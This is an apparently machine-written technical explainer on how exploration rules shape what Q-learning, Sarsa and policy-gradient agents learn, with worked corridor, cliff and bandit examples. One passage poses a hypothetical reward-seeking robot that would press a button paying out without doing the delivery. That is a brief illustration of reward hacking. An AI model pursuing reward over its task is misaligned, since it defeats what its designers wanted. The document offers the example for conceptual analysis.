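# How exploration determines what a reinforcement learning agent learns, and when the result is reward-maximising

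## What a reinforcement learning agent learns from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, which scores the result. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models.

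In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, a learner that mislabels a photograph sees the correct label. A reinforcement learning agent sees only the reward for the action it took, and gets no direct information about the actions it passed over. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of MIT's course notes, concludes that the agent influences what data it obtains and that its mistakes reduce its reward while it is still learning. Apart from whatever the designers build in at the start, then, what the agent can learn depends on its exploration policy, the rule by which it chooses what to try.

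### A robot and two corridors

The MIT notes contain an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot stands at a junction. If it moves left, it collects a reward of 1 and returns to the junction. If it moves right, it walks down a ten-step hallway, collects a reward of 1000 at the end and then returns to the junction. Suppose also that the robot cannot turn round in the hallway, so it only has a real choice at the junction.

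The *state* is the robot's situation as the learning algorithm represents it. Here it is only the robot's position, numbered from 0 at the junction to 9 at the last step before the large reward. The *actions* are left and right. The *reward* is 1 for going left, 1000 for the final step of the hallway and 0 for every other step. An *episode* is one run from the junction to a nonzero reward.

A *Markov decision process* formally describes such a set-up. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward rule R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the robot, every probability p(s′ | s, a) is 0 or 1. In most applications, chance plays a larger part, and the agent usually doesn't know the probabilities or the reward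 rule in advance.

A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single score for an episode, and that score is the *return*, the sum of the rewards, with later rewards possibly discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a book-length overview, interprets γ as the assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. With γ = 0.9, going left returns 1, while going right returns 0.9⁹ × 1000, or about 387.4, because the reward of 1000 comes nine steps later. Going right is therefore better. If γ were below about 0.46, going left would be better, so which policy is best depends on how the return is defined.

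The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following a stated policy afterwards. At the junction, the Q-value of left is 1 and that of right is 387.4. An agent that had the correct Q-values for the best policy would only need to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state. A learning agent has only estimates, which commonly start at zero.

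### Once round the training loop

Two policies are at work during training. The exploration policy (textbooks also say behaviour policy) chooses the actions while the agent collects data. The *learned policy* is the rule the agent follows when deliberate exploration is switched off. In most systems the engineers construct the exploration policy from the current learned policy by adding some randomness, and this closes a loop:

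1. The exploration policy picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state.
2. The learning algorithm uses this record to update the agent's estimates, or the parameters of its policy.
3. The update changes the learned policy, and with it the exploration policy.
4. The changed exploration policy visits different states and tries different actions, so the next data differ from the last.

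How much the exploration policy matters is visible in the formula for the probability of an episode. Leaving out the reward term, Murphy writes it as

p(episode) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where π is the policy that collects the data. The environment fixes all the other factors. If π gives an action probability zero in some state, every episode containing that choice has probability zero, and a longer training run does not help.

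Suppose a robot always chooses the action with the highest estimate, flips a coin to break ties, and starts with all its estimates at zero. If the coin comes up left, the robot collects 1 and its estimate for left rises to 1, while its estimate for right stays at 0. It then goes left in every later episode. Each episode confirms its estimate for left, which is exactly correct, but the robot never gets data that could correct its estimate for right, which is off by 387.4.

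One lucky trip down the hallway would not be enough either, at least under *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ).

The learning rate α sets how far each estimate moves towards its target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. Because the rule uses estimates from only one step ahead, the payment affects estimates one position further back on each trip. The MIT notes work through an example with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. After the first trip, only position 9 has a non-zero estimate, 1000. The second trip gives position 8 an estimate of 900, and the third gives position 7 an estimate of 810. At the junction, the estimate for going right stays at 0 until the tenth trip, when it becomes 387.4. So the coin-flipping robot finds the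 better corridor only if its coin comes up right ten times in a row, a chance of 1 in 1,024.

### Two common rules for trying things

The simplest remedy is to make the agent sometimes ignore its own estimates. Under *epsilon-greedy* choice the agent takes the action it currently rates best, except that with probability ε it draws an action uniformly from all those available. With |A| actions to choose from, this gives

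π(a | s) = 1 − ε + ε/|A| for the action with the highest estimate,

π(a | s) = ε/|A| for each of the others.

The random draw can also land on the top-rated action, which is why that action gets the extra ε/|A|. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the top-rated action has probability 0.95 and the other has 0.05. A robot that has settled on left now enters the hallway in about one episode in twenty. It needs ten trips before the estimate at the junction changes, so it needs roughly 200 episodes to discover that right is better. After that it goes right 95% of the time.

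*Softmax* choice, or Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of an action depend on how good the action looks:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all the actions b available in the state. The temperature τ controls the spread: near zero the rule almost always picks the top-rated action, and at high temperatures it approaches a uniform draw. Murphy sets the two rules side by side for pairs of estimates, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1:

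| Estimate for action 1 | Estimate for action 2 | Epsilon-greedy: probability of action 2 | Softmax: probability of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 4.90 | 5.10 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 7.00 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Epsilon-greedy choice depends only on the ranking of the estimates, so a tiny change in them can flip the probabilities from one extreme to the other. Softmax choice depends on the size of the gap between them. Whether this helps depends on the scale of the rewards. With estimates of 1 for left and 0 for right, a softmax robot at τ = 1 tries the hallway in about 27% of episodes, far more often than the epsilon-greedy robot. If the left corridor's reward were 100, the hallway would still be better, at 387.4, but once the softmax robot had sampled the left corridor, its probability of going right would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically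 zero. The epsilon-greedy robot would still go right in one episode out of twenty. Neither formula includes how often the agent has tried an action, so neither distinguishes a corridor that has proved poor from one the robot has hardly entered.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

When the exploration policy and the learned policy differ, a learning algorithm can estimate the value of either. An *on-policy* method learns about the policy that is collecting the data, including its random moves. An *off-policy* method learns about one policy from data that another produced. Murphy notes that the data can also come from human demonstrations.

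Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent does there. The on-policy counterpart is *Sarsa*, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Its target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the exploration policy picks next. If that policy sometimes makes random moves that reduce its return, Sarsa's estimates include the reduction, while Q-learning's estimates describe an agent that will make no such moves in future. Q-learning can therefore learn the Q-values of the best policy while following a quite different one, provided, among other conditions, that it keeps trying every action in every state. It still needs data, so a robot that never enters the hallway learns no more about it with an off-policy method than with an on-policy one.

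### Learning values and adjusting a policy

In *value-based* methods such as Q-learning and Sarsa, the agent stores value estimates and derives its behaviour from them. *Policy-based* methods represent the policy directly, typically as a neural network whose parameters θ determine the probability of each action. They search for parameters that increase the expected return J(θ). The most common approach, the *policy gradient*, uses sampled episodes to estimate the direction in which changing θ would increase J, then adjusts θ slightly in that direction. Roughly, if an action led to a higher return than usual, the update makes that action more probable.

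REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, updates the policy at the end of an episode, crediting each action with the return that followed it. The robot's first trip down the hallway therefore already makes it more likely to go right at the junction, whereas Q-learning needed ten trips. But estimates based on whole episodes tend to be noisy, so many systems combine the two approaches. These *actor-critic* methods train a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic) that makes the policy's updates less noisy.

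"Policy-based" and "on-policy" mean different things. Murphy classifies REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, as policy-based and on-policy, but soft actor-critic as policy-based and off-policy.

For exploration, the more important difference between value-based and policy-gradient agents is the source of their randomness. Value-based agents usually add randomness when choosing actions, as with the ε in epsilon-greedy selection, and engineers can set or remove it without changing the value estimates. A typical policy-gradient agent explores by sampling actions from the policy being trained, so an update that makes one action more probable also makes the alternatives rarer in the next batch of data.

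### Three meanings of "the agent maximises reward"

Murphy writes that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards, and the MIT notes define it in nearly the same words. This is a reasonable way to define the problem, since it gives a standard for judging policies. But when the same sentence is used to describe an agent that has finished training, it can be read as any of three claims.

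It can mean that the agent is *reward-maximising*, i.e. that its behaviour earns the highest expected return possible in its environment. A robot that goes right in every episode meets this standard, but the robot that settled on left does not, even though its estimate for left is accurate.

It can also mean that the agent has reached the *exploration-conscious optimum*, the policy that earns the most reward given that the agent will keep mixing in exploratory actions. With ε fixed at 0.1, the robot's best possible average is 0.95 × 387.4 + 0.05 × 1, or about 368. In this example the preferred action is the same with or without the random moves. But if there were an open stairwell beside the hallway, and a random step could end in a fall with a large enough penalty, left may become the better choice for a robot that still makes random moves, even though right would still be better without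 them.

Or it can mean that the agent is *reward-seeking*: it pursues reward as its goal and would choose reward over the task if the two no longer went together. Suppose the 1000 is payment for delivering a parcel to the end of the hallway, and that after training someone installs a button at the junction that triggers the same payment without a delivery. A reward-seeking robot that knew what the button did would press it, whereas a robot that had come to pursue deliveries would still carry the parcel down the hallway. Their training records could be identical, because the payment and the delivery always came together during training.

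An agent can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. The robot that delivers every parcel and ignores the button was reward-maximising throughout its training, but not reward-seeking. A reward-seeking agent could also collect a reward of only 1 per episode, because it had never gone far enough down the hallway to find the rest.

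## Which policy a value-learning agent reaches

The simplest value-learning agent keeps a separate estimate for every pair of state and action in a lookup table. If training continues forever, one can prove where these estimates settle, and therefore whether the agent becomes reward-maximising or reaches only the exploration-conscious optimum. Which of the two it reaches depends on the update rule and on whether the random moves fade out during training.

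### Where the two updates lead

Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), and Sarsa moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action chosen by the exploration policy. The two targets are equal when a′ is the highest-valued action in s′, so the algorithms differ only when the next action is exploratory.

Q-learning's table converges to Q*, the Q-values of the best policy. These are the only numbers that satisfy

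Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max_b Q*(s′, b)

for every state and action, with the sum running over next states s′. There is only one solution because each round of updates shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ on average: if γ = 0.9 and no estimate is off by more than 100, no target is off by more than 90 on average. The exploration policy does not appear in the equation. Two Q-learning agents that explore in quite different ways therefore end up with the same table, provided both explore enough, and an agent that picks the top-rated action from that table is reward-maximising. (This is a result about estimates and behaviour, and it leaves open what the agent pursues.)

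Sarsa's target contains a′, the next action the agent takes, so its limit depends on how the agent explores. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) gave what they believed were the first convergence proofs for any on-policy method. They treat fading and persistent exploration separately, and the limits differ.

### Why every action needs endless trials

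Both algorithms require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. This requirement follows from the conditions on the learning rates. For each pair of state and action, the learning rates must add up to infinity, while their squares must add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions. The infinite sum lets the estimate move any distance from its starting value, and the finite sum of squares ensures that random variation in the rewards averages out. A pair's estimate changes only when the agent visits that pair, so its learning rates can add up to infinity only if the agent visits it infinitely often.

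An action the agent never tries keeps its initial estimate, like the hallway the coin-flipping robot never entered. A few tries may not be enough. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 4. The first is better on average, but there is a one in eight chance that its first three tries all give nothing, and an agent that then abandons it will never correct its estimate. The error also spreads to earlier states, because their targets are calculated from the estimates for the states that follow.

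This requirement on exploration is enough for Q-learning to learn the best policy, given some technical conditions: a finite number of states and actions, rewards of bounded variance, and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A Q-learning agent could act uniformly at random throughout training, collect very little reward, and still end up with a table that gives the best policy.

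Meeting the requirement gives a guarantee for every environment of this kind, but an agent may do well without meeting it. Singh and colleagues point out that the strongest backgammon program of the time, and leading systems for controlling lifts and scheduling work on the space shuttle, had learned without deliberate exploration.

### Exploration that fades

For Sarsa, endless visits are not enough. If the agent acts at random forever, its Sarsa table converges to the Q-values of an agent that acts at random forever. Singh and colleagues therefore add a second condition, and call the combination *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration*, or GLIE:

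1. The agent tries each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
2. In the limit, it picks the action with the highest estimate with probability 1.

So exploration has to fade, but slowly. Epsilon-greedy choice works with ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c is a constant between 0 and 1. This ε goes to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees infinitely many tries of each action. With ε = c/n(s)², the sum would stay below 1.65, so the agent would make fewer than two exploratory draws per state on average, however long it trained. Even the valid schedule is very slow, since with c just under 1, a million visits to a state bring only about 14 exploratory draws. The guarantee of infinitely many tries therefore doesn't limit how long training takes.

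Softmax choice can also satisfy both conditions if the temperature in each state is C(s)/ln n(s), where C(s) is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates there. Dividing by the logarithm makes the agent gradually greedier. Multiplying by the gap solves the scale problem that a fixed temperature caused in the two corridors. With this temperature, even the lowest-rated of m actions keeps a probability of at least 1/(m × n(s)).

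Under a GLIE exploration policy, Sarsa's table converges to Q* and the agent's behaviour converges to a best policy. The proof treats Sarsa as Q-learning with a disturbance. Its target equals Q-learning's target plus

γ [ Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b) ],

and the bracket is zero whenever a′ is the top-rated action. As exploratory moves become rarer, the average size of this extra term shrinks to nothing, and what remains is Q-learning. A GLIE policy helps Q-learning too. Its table would converge to Q* anyway, but now the agent's conduct during training also approaches the best policy.

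### Exploration that never fades

Designers often keep ε fixed, which lets the agent go on adapting if the environment changes. Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa still converges in this case, but to a different table, Q̄:

Q̄(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ (1 − ε) max_b Q̄(s′, b) + (ε/|A|) Σ_b Q̄(s′, b) ].

The bracketed term is the average value of the next state under epsilon-greedy choice. An agent that ranks its actions by Q̄ earns the highest return of any agent that explores this way. Its policy is the exploration-conscious optimum, which Singh and colleagues call the optimal restricted policy. Q-learning generally does not find this policy, because Q* does not account for future random moves.

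The theorem covers every exploration rule that assigns a fixed probability to each rank (the top-rated action, the second, and so on). Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it has an awkward requirement that the learning rates shrink to zero while exploration continues, so in the limit the agent still explores but no longer learns from it.

The theorem does not cover softmax choice with a fixed temperature, because its probabilities depend on the estimates themselves and not just on their ranks. Singh and colleagues conjecture that the result fails there, because related algorithms can have more than one possible limit. The proof requires that a change in an estimate never produces a larger change in the average, which holds when each rank has a fixed weight but can fail for softmax. For example, at temperature 1, two actions with estimates 0 and 2 have a softmax average of 1.76. If the higher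 estimate rises by 1, to 3, the average rises by 1.10, to 2.86.

The theorem for persistent exploration covers epsilon-greedy choice with a fixed ε, which is a policy that depends only on the current state. Yet Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, write that for such policies "we still know nothing about the behavior of tabular SARSA for control". Taken literally, this is too strong. They credit Singh and colleagues with the GLIE result but do not mention the one for persistent exploration. Their remark fits softmax choice with a fixed temperature better, though even there they list convergence proofs for policies that change only slightly when the estimates change. Those proofs are for linear function approximation, which includes tables as a special case.

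### A cliff path in numbers

The gap between the two limits can be large. Suppose an agent can take either of two routes. The cliff path is five steps long and gives a reward of 10 at the end, but a fall gives −100 and ends the episode. The detour is safe and gives a reward of 6. At each step of the cliff path, one of the four available actions leads over the edge and, for simplicity, the other three all move the agent forward. Rewards are not discounted.

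With ε = 0.1, the agent makes a random draw on one step in ten, and a quarter of those draws are fatal, so the chance of a fall is 0.025 per step. The agent survives all five steps with probability 0.975⁵, or about 0.881. The cliff path is therefore worth

0.881 × 10 − 0.119 × 100 ≈ −3.1.

Sarsa's estimates reach this figure by working back from the end of the path. The estimate is 7.25 with one step left, 4.57 with two, then 1.95, −0.59 and finally −3.08 at the start. Q-learning's estimate is 10 all along the path because its target always uses the value of the best next action. The detour is worth 6, so at the fork Sarsa settles on the detour and Q-learning settles on the cliff path.

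The Sarsa agent does much better than the Q-learning agent while exploration continues. Once exploration stops, the Q-learning agent earns 10 per episode and the Sarsa agent still earns 6. Both agents' value tables are correct, but the Q-learning table contains the returns expected without further exploration, while the Sarsa table contains those expected if exploration continues.

How much exploration there is determines which route Sarsa prefers:

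| ε | Value of the cliff path with exploration | Sarsa's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −14.9 | detour |
| 0.10 | −3.1 | detour |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | detour |
| 0.03 | 5.9 | detour |
| 0.02 | 7.3 | cliff path |
| 0.01 | 8.6 | cliff path |
| 0 | 10.0 | cliff path |

The preference changes just below ε = 0.03, where 110 × (1 − ε/4)⁵ − 100 equals 6. So Sarsa learns a different policy with ε = 0.01 than with ε = 0.1, even when the environment and rewards are the same.

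The best-known experiment of this kind is the cliff-walking grid in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, where the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) recounts that Sarsa outperforms Q-learning there during training, because an agent that still makes random moves does badly along the edge, and Sarsa learns to keep a safe distance.

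Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, uses a similar grid in which the agent receives a reward of −100 for a fall, +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The shortest route takes eleven moves, and on nine of them one of the four actions leads over the edge. An agent that follows this route with ε = 0.1 would fall in roughly one episode in five. Jensen also shows that squares near the cliff have low values when the agent moves at random, even if they are close to the goal, whereas every square has a high value under the best policy.

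Exploration can change which action has the higher value even when no action leads to disaster. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and γ = 0.9, in which two actions are worth 75.8 and 74.9 without exploration, but 58.6 and 58.8 if the agent explores on half its steps.

### Exploration as part of the environment

Shani and colleagues study the exploration-conscious optimum more generally. Their agent follows its own policy with probability 1 − α and explores with probability α by following a fixed policy π₀. Here α no longer denotes the learning rate. If π₀ chooses actions uniformly at random, α is the ε of epsilon-greedy choice.

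Their main device is to count the random moves as part of the environment. In what they call the *surrogate* decision process, the agent chooses an action, but with probability α the environment replaces it with a draw from π₀. The rewards and transition probabilities become

r_α(s, a) = (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r₀(s)

p_α(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) p(s′ | s, a) + α p₀(s′ | s)

where r₀ and p₀ are the averages under π₀. In the cliff example, this amounts to a wind that blows the walker over the edge on 2.5% of steps. A policy earns exactly as much in the surrogate as its mixture with π₀ earns in the original environment. The exploration-conscious optimum is therefore the ordinary optimum of a slightly different environment, and standard methods can find it.

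Shani and colleagues prove that switching off exploration in such a policy never lowers the expected return from any state. In each state the policy picks the action that is best given that random moves will continue, so replacing a random action with that one can't lower the return. At ε = 0.02, for example, switching off exploration raises the expected return of the agent on the cliff path from 7.3 to 10. But the guarantee only compares the policy with its own noisy version. An agent that learned to take the detour at ε = 0.1 still takes it after exploration is switched off, so its return stays below 10.

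Less exploration does not always mean a higher return, either. In one of the paper's examples, π₀ always picks the same action and makes up a quarter of the agent's behaviour during training. Cutting its share from a quarter to a tenth raises the value of the starting state from 0.7875γ to 0.81γ, but cutting it to zero raises the value only to 0.80γ. Both values are higher than at the training level, as the theorem requires.

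### How far the compromise can fall short

Real agents also have errors in their estimates. Shani and colleagues bound the combined loss from exploration and error, for an agent that is still exploring:

largest loss in any state ≤ αL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ/(1 − γ)

The loss is the difference between the best possible expected return and the one the agent actually gets. The symbols are:

- α is the exploratory share, and γ the discount factor.
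- L is the most that a single step under π₀ can cost, in any state, if the agent acts optimally before and after it.
- δ is the largest error in the agent's estimates of the surrogate's optimal values.

The first term is the bias from aiming at the exploration-conscious optimum instead of the true one, and it grows with α. The second is the damage from wrong estimates, which shrinks as α grows because the agent relies on its estimates less often. For a given δ, the bound is lower with exploration than without it only if L is less than 2γδ, meaning that the loss from one random step must be less than about twice the estimation error.

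L is large next to a cliff. On the last step of the path above, the best action is worth 10 and a uniform draw is worth −17.5, so L is 27.5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 275, whereas the actual loss is about 13 in the worst state. The bound allows for an agent that faces, on every step forever, the choice where a uniform draw loses the most. Shani and colleagues give a one-state example where this happens and the first term is exact. In an environment with one short dangerous stretch, the bound is a poor estimate of the loss.

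A possible remedy is to explore less where random moves are harmful. Shani and colleagues tried this in a maze with a cliff and a narrow passage between the start and the goal. They placed small rewards near the start. When agents explored on 30% of steps everywhere, the exploration-conscious optimum was to stay on the start's side of the passage. Reducing exploration to 10% in and around the passage improved the results of the exploration-conscious agents but did not help ordinary Q-learning.

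### Noise around a chosen action

In many robotics tasks an action is a number, such as the force on a joint, and agents usually explore by adding Gaussian noise to the number they choose. The guarantee about switching exploration off then fails. Shani and colleagues show this with a single state in which the reward has two humps, centred at −1 and 1, with a dip between them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best value to aim at is 0, because the noise often carries the action onto one of the humps. This earns slightly more than 0.23 on average. When the noise is switched off, the agent still chooses 0 and earns less than 0.21, although aiming at either hump would earn about 0.29.

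With Gaussian noise, the agent almost never takes exactly the action at the centre of the noise, so the best action to centre the noise on can be a poor one to take. Epsilon-greedy exploration doesn't have this problem because the agent takes its preferred action unaltered on most steps.

### Tests on games and simulated robots

Shani and colleagues tested two ways of making deep reinforcement learning exploration-conscious. The *expected* version changes the target to average over future random actions, much as Q̄ does. The *surrogate* version keeps the usual target but records the action the agent chose, even on steps where a random action replaced it. In theory, both aim at the same policy.

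They compared both with Double DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, on five Atari games in which a wrong move can end the episode. The agents explored on 1% of steps in training and 0.1% in testing. These are the test scores, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Game | Double DQN | Expected version | Surrogate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 402 ± 14 | 390 ± 5 | 392 ± 5 |
| Fishing Derby | −37 ± 15 | −19 ± 34 | −3 ± 19 |
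| Frostbite | 1720 ± 191 | 1638 ± 292 | 2686 ± 278 |
| Qbert | 15627 ± 497 | 15780 ± 206 | 16082 ± 338 |
| Riverraid | 9049 ± 443 | 9491 ± 802 | 12846 ± 241 |

The surrogate version has clear gains in Frostbite and Riverraid, and probably in Fishing Derby. The expected version is hard to tell apart from the baseline. Both versions have the same optimum, so that alone can't explain the gains, and some of them may come from how the surrogate version records its data. Shani and colleagues chose these games because they resemble cliff walking, so the results are weaker evidence about Atari games in general.

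They added Gaussian noise to DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and ran it on six simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator, averaging over ten runs. For the running robot HalfCheetah, the surrogate version raised the test score, which was measured without noise, from 2729 to 4579. For the one-legged Hopper, it raised the training score from 1864 to 2566, but the test scores were 3099 for the baseline and 3037 for the surrogate version. The Hopper result fits the theory well, because a policy suited to noise earned more with noise but had no advantage without it.

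### When shared parameters replace the table

The convergence proofs above for Q-learning and Sarsa all assume a table. When there are too many states for a table, the agent has to compute its estimates from a smaller set of shared parameters, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. In the simplest case, *linear function approximation*, each estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. The weights usually can't fit every state at once, and they tend to fit best the states the agent visits most often. How often the agent visits each state therefore affects the estimates even after unlimited training, unlike in Q-learning with a table.

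Q-learning may never settle, since its weights can grow without limit. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that the weights end up in a bounded region for a version of linear Sarsa that changes its exploration policy only between episodes, but they may keep moving within that region forever. The weights move towards a point that depends on the current epsilon-greedy policy. When they move far enough to change the top-rated action, the policy changes, and so does the point.

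Zhang and colleagues reproduce this in Gordon's tiny example. From the start, one action leads to a state with a reward of −2 and the other to a state with a reward of −1. Both states share a single weight, so the agent has one estimate for both, which depends on which action it has been taking lately. With near-greedy softmax choice, the estimates kept oscillating, but the oscillation stopped when Zhang and colleagues scaled the rewards down to a tenth.

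They also prove that the weights of linear Sarsa stay within a comparatively small region if the rewards are small enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to changes in the value estimates. But their theorem doesn't bound the return of the resulting policy, and Gordon says his own bound gives little reason to expect useful estimates. Neither proof extends to the neural networks in the Atari and robot experiments.

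## Which policy a policy-gradient agent reaches

A policy-gradient agent usually explores with the policy it is training, so the policy it learns can depend heavily on chance events early in training, unlike the values that a Q-learning table converges to. The simplest problem in which this happens is a *bandit*, which has one state and one decision per episode. The agent chooses an action, or *arm*, and receives a reward, and the episode ends.

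### The update on two arms

Suppose arm 1 always pays 1 and arm 2 always pays 0.7. The agent stores two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and draws arm 1 with probability

p = exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂)).

This is the formula for Boltzmann exploration at temperature 1, but θ₁ and θ₂ are not estimates of reward. They can grow without limit, so training can bring p arbitrarily close to 1.

REINFORCE changes each parameter by the learning rate η, times the reward r, times the derivative of the log-probability of the arm drawn. With respect to θ₁, that derivative is 1 − p for arm 1 and −p for arm 2. So:

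- if the agent draws arm 1, θ₁ rises by η(1 − p)r;
- if it draws arm 2, θ₁ falls by ηpr.

θ₂ moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Since the agent draws arm 1 with probability p, the average change in θ₁ is

η [ p(1 − p) × 1 − (1 − p)p × 0.7 ] = η × p(1 − p) × 0.3.

The last factor is the gap between the two rewards. The expected return is J = 0.7 + 0.3p, and its derivative with respect to θ₁ is also 0.3p(1 − p), so the average update changes θ₁ in the direction that increases J, wherever the agent starts.

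How steep the hill is depends on p. Leaving out η, the average change is 0.075 at p = 0.5 and about 0.003 at p = 0.01. An agent that has nearly dropped the better arm therefore gets it back very slowly. This is how many steps it takes to return to p = 0.5 with η = 0.1, if every step follows the average update exactly:

| Starting probability of the better arm | Average change in θ₁, before multiplying by η | Steps to reach 0.5 |
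|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 220 |
| 0.01 | 0.0030 | 1,800 |
| 0.001 | 0.00030 | 16,900 |

When the starting probability p is small, dividing it by ten makes the wait nearly ten times longer. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that such plateaus also occur with sampled updates. In their construction, the expected loss stays above 90% of the gap for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability. They also ran a ten-armed bandit from starting probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, and the agents found the best arm only after long plateaus.

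In a real run, recovery comes in jumps. At p = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a typical hundred draws include 99 of the worse arm, each lowering θ₁ by 0.0007, and one of the better arm, which raises it by 0.099. The net gain of 0.03 depends almost entirely on that one draw.

### A run that starts on the worse arm

The update improves the policy on average, but no single run follows that average. With η = 1 and a starting value of p = 0.5, p rises to 0.73 if the agent draws arm 1 first and falls to 0.33 if it draws arm 2 first. The average is 0.53, which is an improvement, but p has fallen in half of all runs.

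They moved the wrong way because the reward of 0.7 is positive, and a positive reward makes whichever arm produced it more probable. REINFORCE has no means of telling from one draw that 0.7 is a poor result. The agent is now more likely to draw arm 2 again, with the same effect:

| Draws of the worse arm in a row | Probability of the better arm afterwards | Share of runs that begin this way |
|---|---|---|
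| 1 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 11% |

The fall in p slows as p shrinks, because each draw of arm 2 lowers θ₁ by an amount proportional to p. After t such draws, p is roughly 1/(1.4t). As with Sarsa's fading ε, these probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent is certain to draw the better arm eventually. When it does, p rises sharply. After five draws of arm 2, for example, a single draw of the better arm raises p from 0.12 back to 0.45.

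However, "eventually" can be a long time. With η = 10, drawing arm 2 first cuts p to 0.0009, and the agent then has about a one-half chance of not trying arm 1 in the next million draws. With η = 1, only about 3 runs in 100,000 go a million draws without trying it.

### What a baseline changes

Engineers usually subtract a number b, the *baseline*, from the reward before making the update. If b does not depend on the arm drawn, the average update stays the same:

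p(1 − p)(1 − b) − (1 − p)p(0.7 − b) = p(1 − p) × 0.3.

Single updates do change with b = 0.85, because arm 1 then scores +0.15 and arm 2 scores −0.15, so drawing arm 2 makes it less probable. At p = 0.5 and η = 1, p moves to 0.54 whichever arm the agent draws, so an unlucky first draw no longer favours arm 2.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the choice of baseline changes how an agent behaves, as well as reducing the variance of its updates, which is the textbook reason for using one. Chung and colleagues calculated the baseline that minimises the variance, then ran agents with that baseline plus 1/2 and minus 1/2. Both shifts give exactly the same variance, but the agents behaved differently. With the lower baseline, most rewards are above the baseline, so the agent rapidly settles on whatever it has been doing, which Chung and colleagues call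 *committal* behaviour. With the higher baseline, most rewards are below it, which pushes the agent towards the arms it has not just tried.

Their test problem was a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, in which the best arm started with a probability of 0.6%. They plotted 15 runs for each baseline. Some runs ended on the second-best arm under both the lower baseline and the minimum-variance baseline. None did under the higher baseline or when the baseline was the policy's current expected reward, the usual choice in practice. In this problem, the result depends on whether the baseline is above or below 0.7. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes every draw, of any arm, count in favour of the best arm, whereas one below 0.7 reinforces drawing the second-best arm.

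No one knows that interval in advance, and a baseline estimated from experience can fall outside it. Mei and colleagues subtracted the running average of past rewards and found, to their surprise, that agents with a bad start did worse than they did with no baseline. Their explanation is that these agents mostly draw a mediocre arm, so the average settles near that arm's reward. A rare draw of the best arm then raises that arm's probability by much less than it would without the baseline.

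### When commitment is permanent

Chung and colleagues ran those agents with the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that rescales each step to allow for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. For a softmax bandit this amounts to dividing the update by the probability of the arm drawn:

θ_a ← θ_a + η (r − b) / π(a), for the arm a that the agent drew.

In the earlier example, the division stops the updates from shrinking as p shrinks. Each draw of arm 2 now raises θ₂ by at least 0.7η, so p shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. The successive probabilities of drawing arm 1 then have a finite sum, and the agent may never draw it. With η = 1, no baseline and an initial p of 0.5, the agent draws the worse arm forever in about a third of runs.

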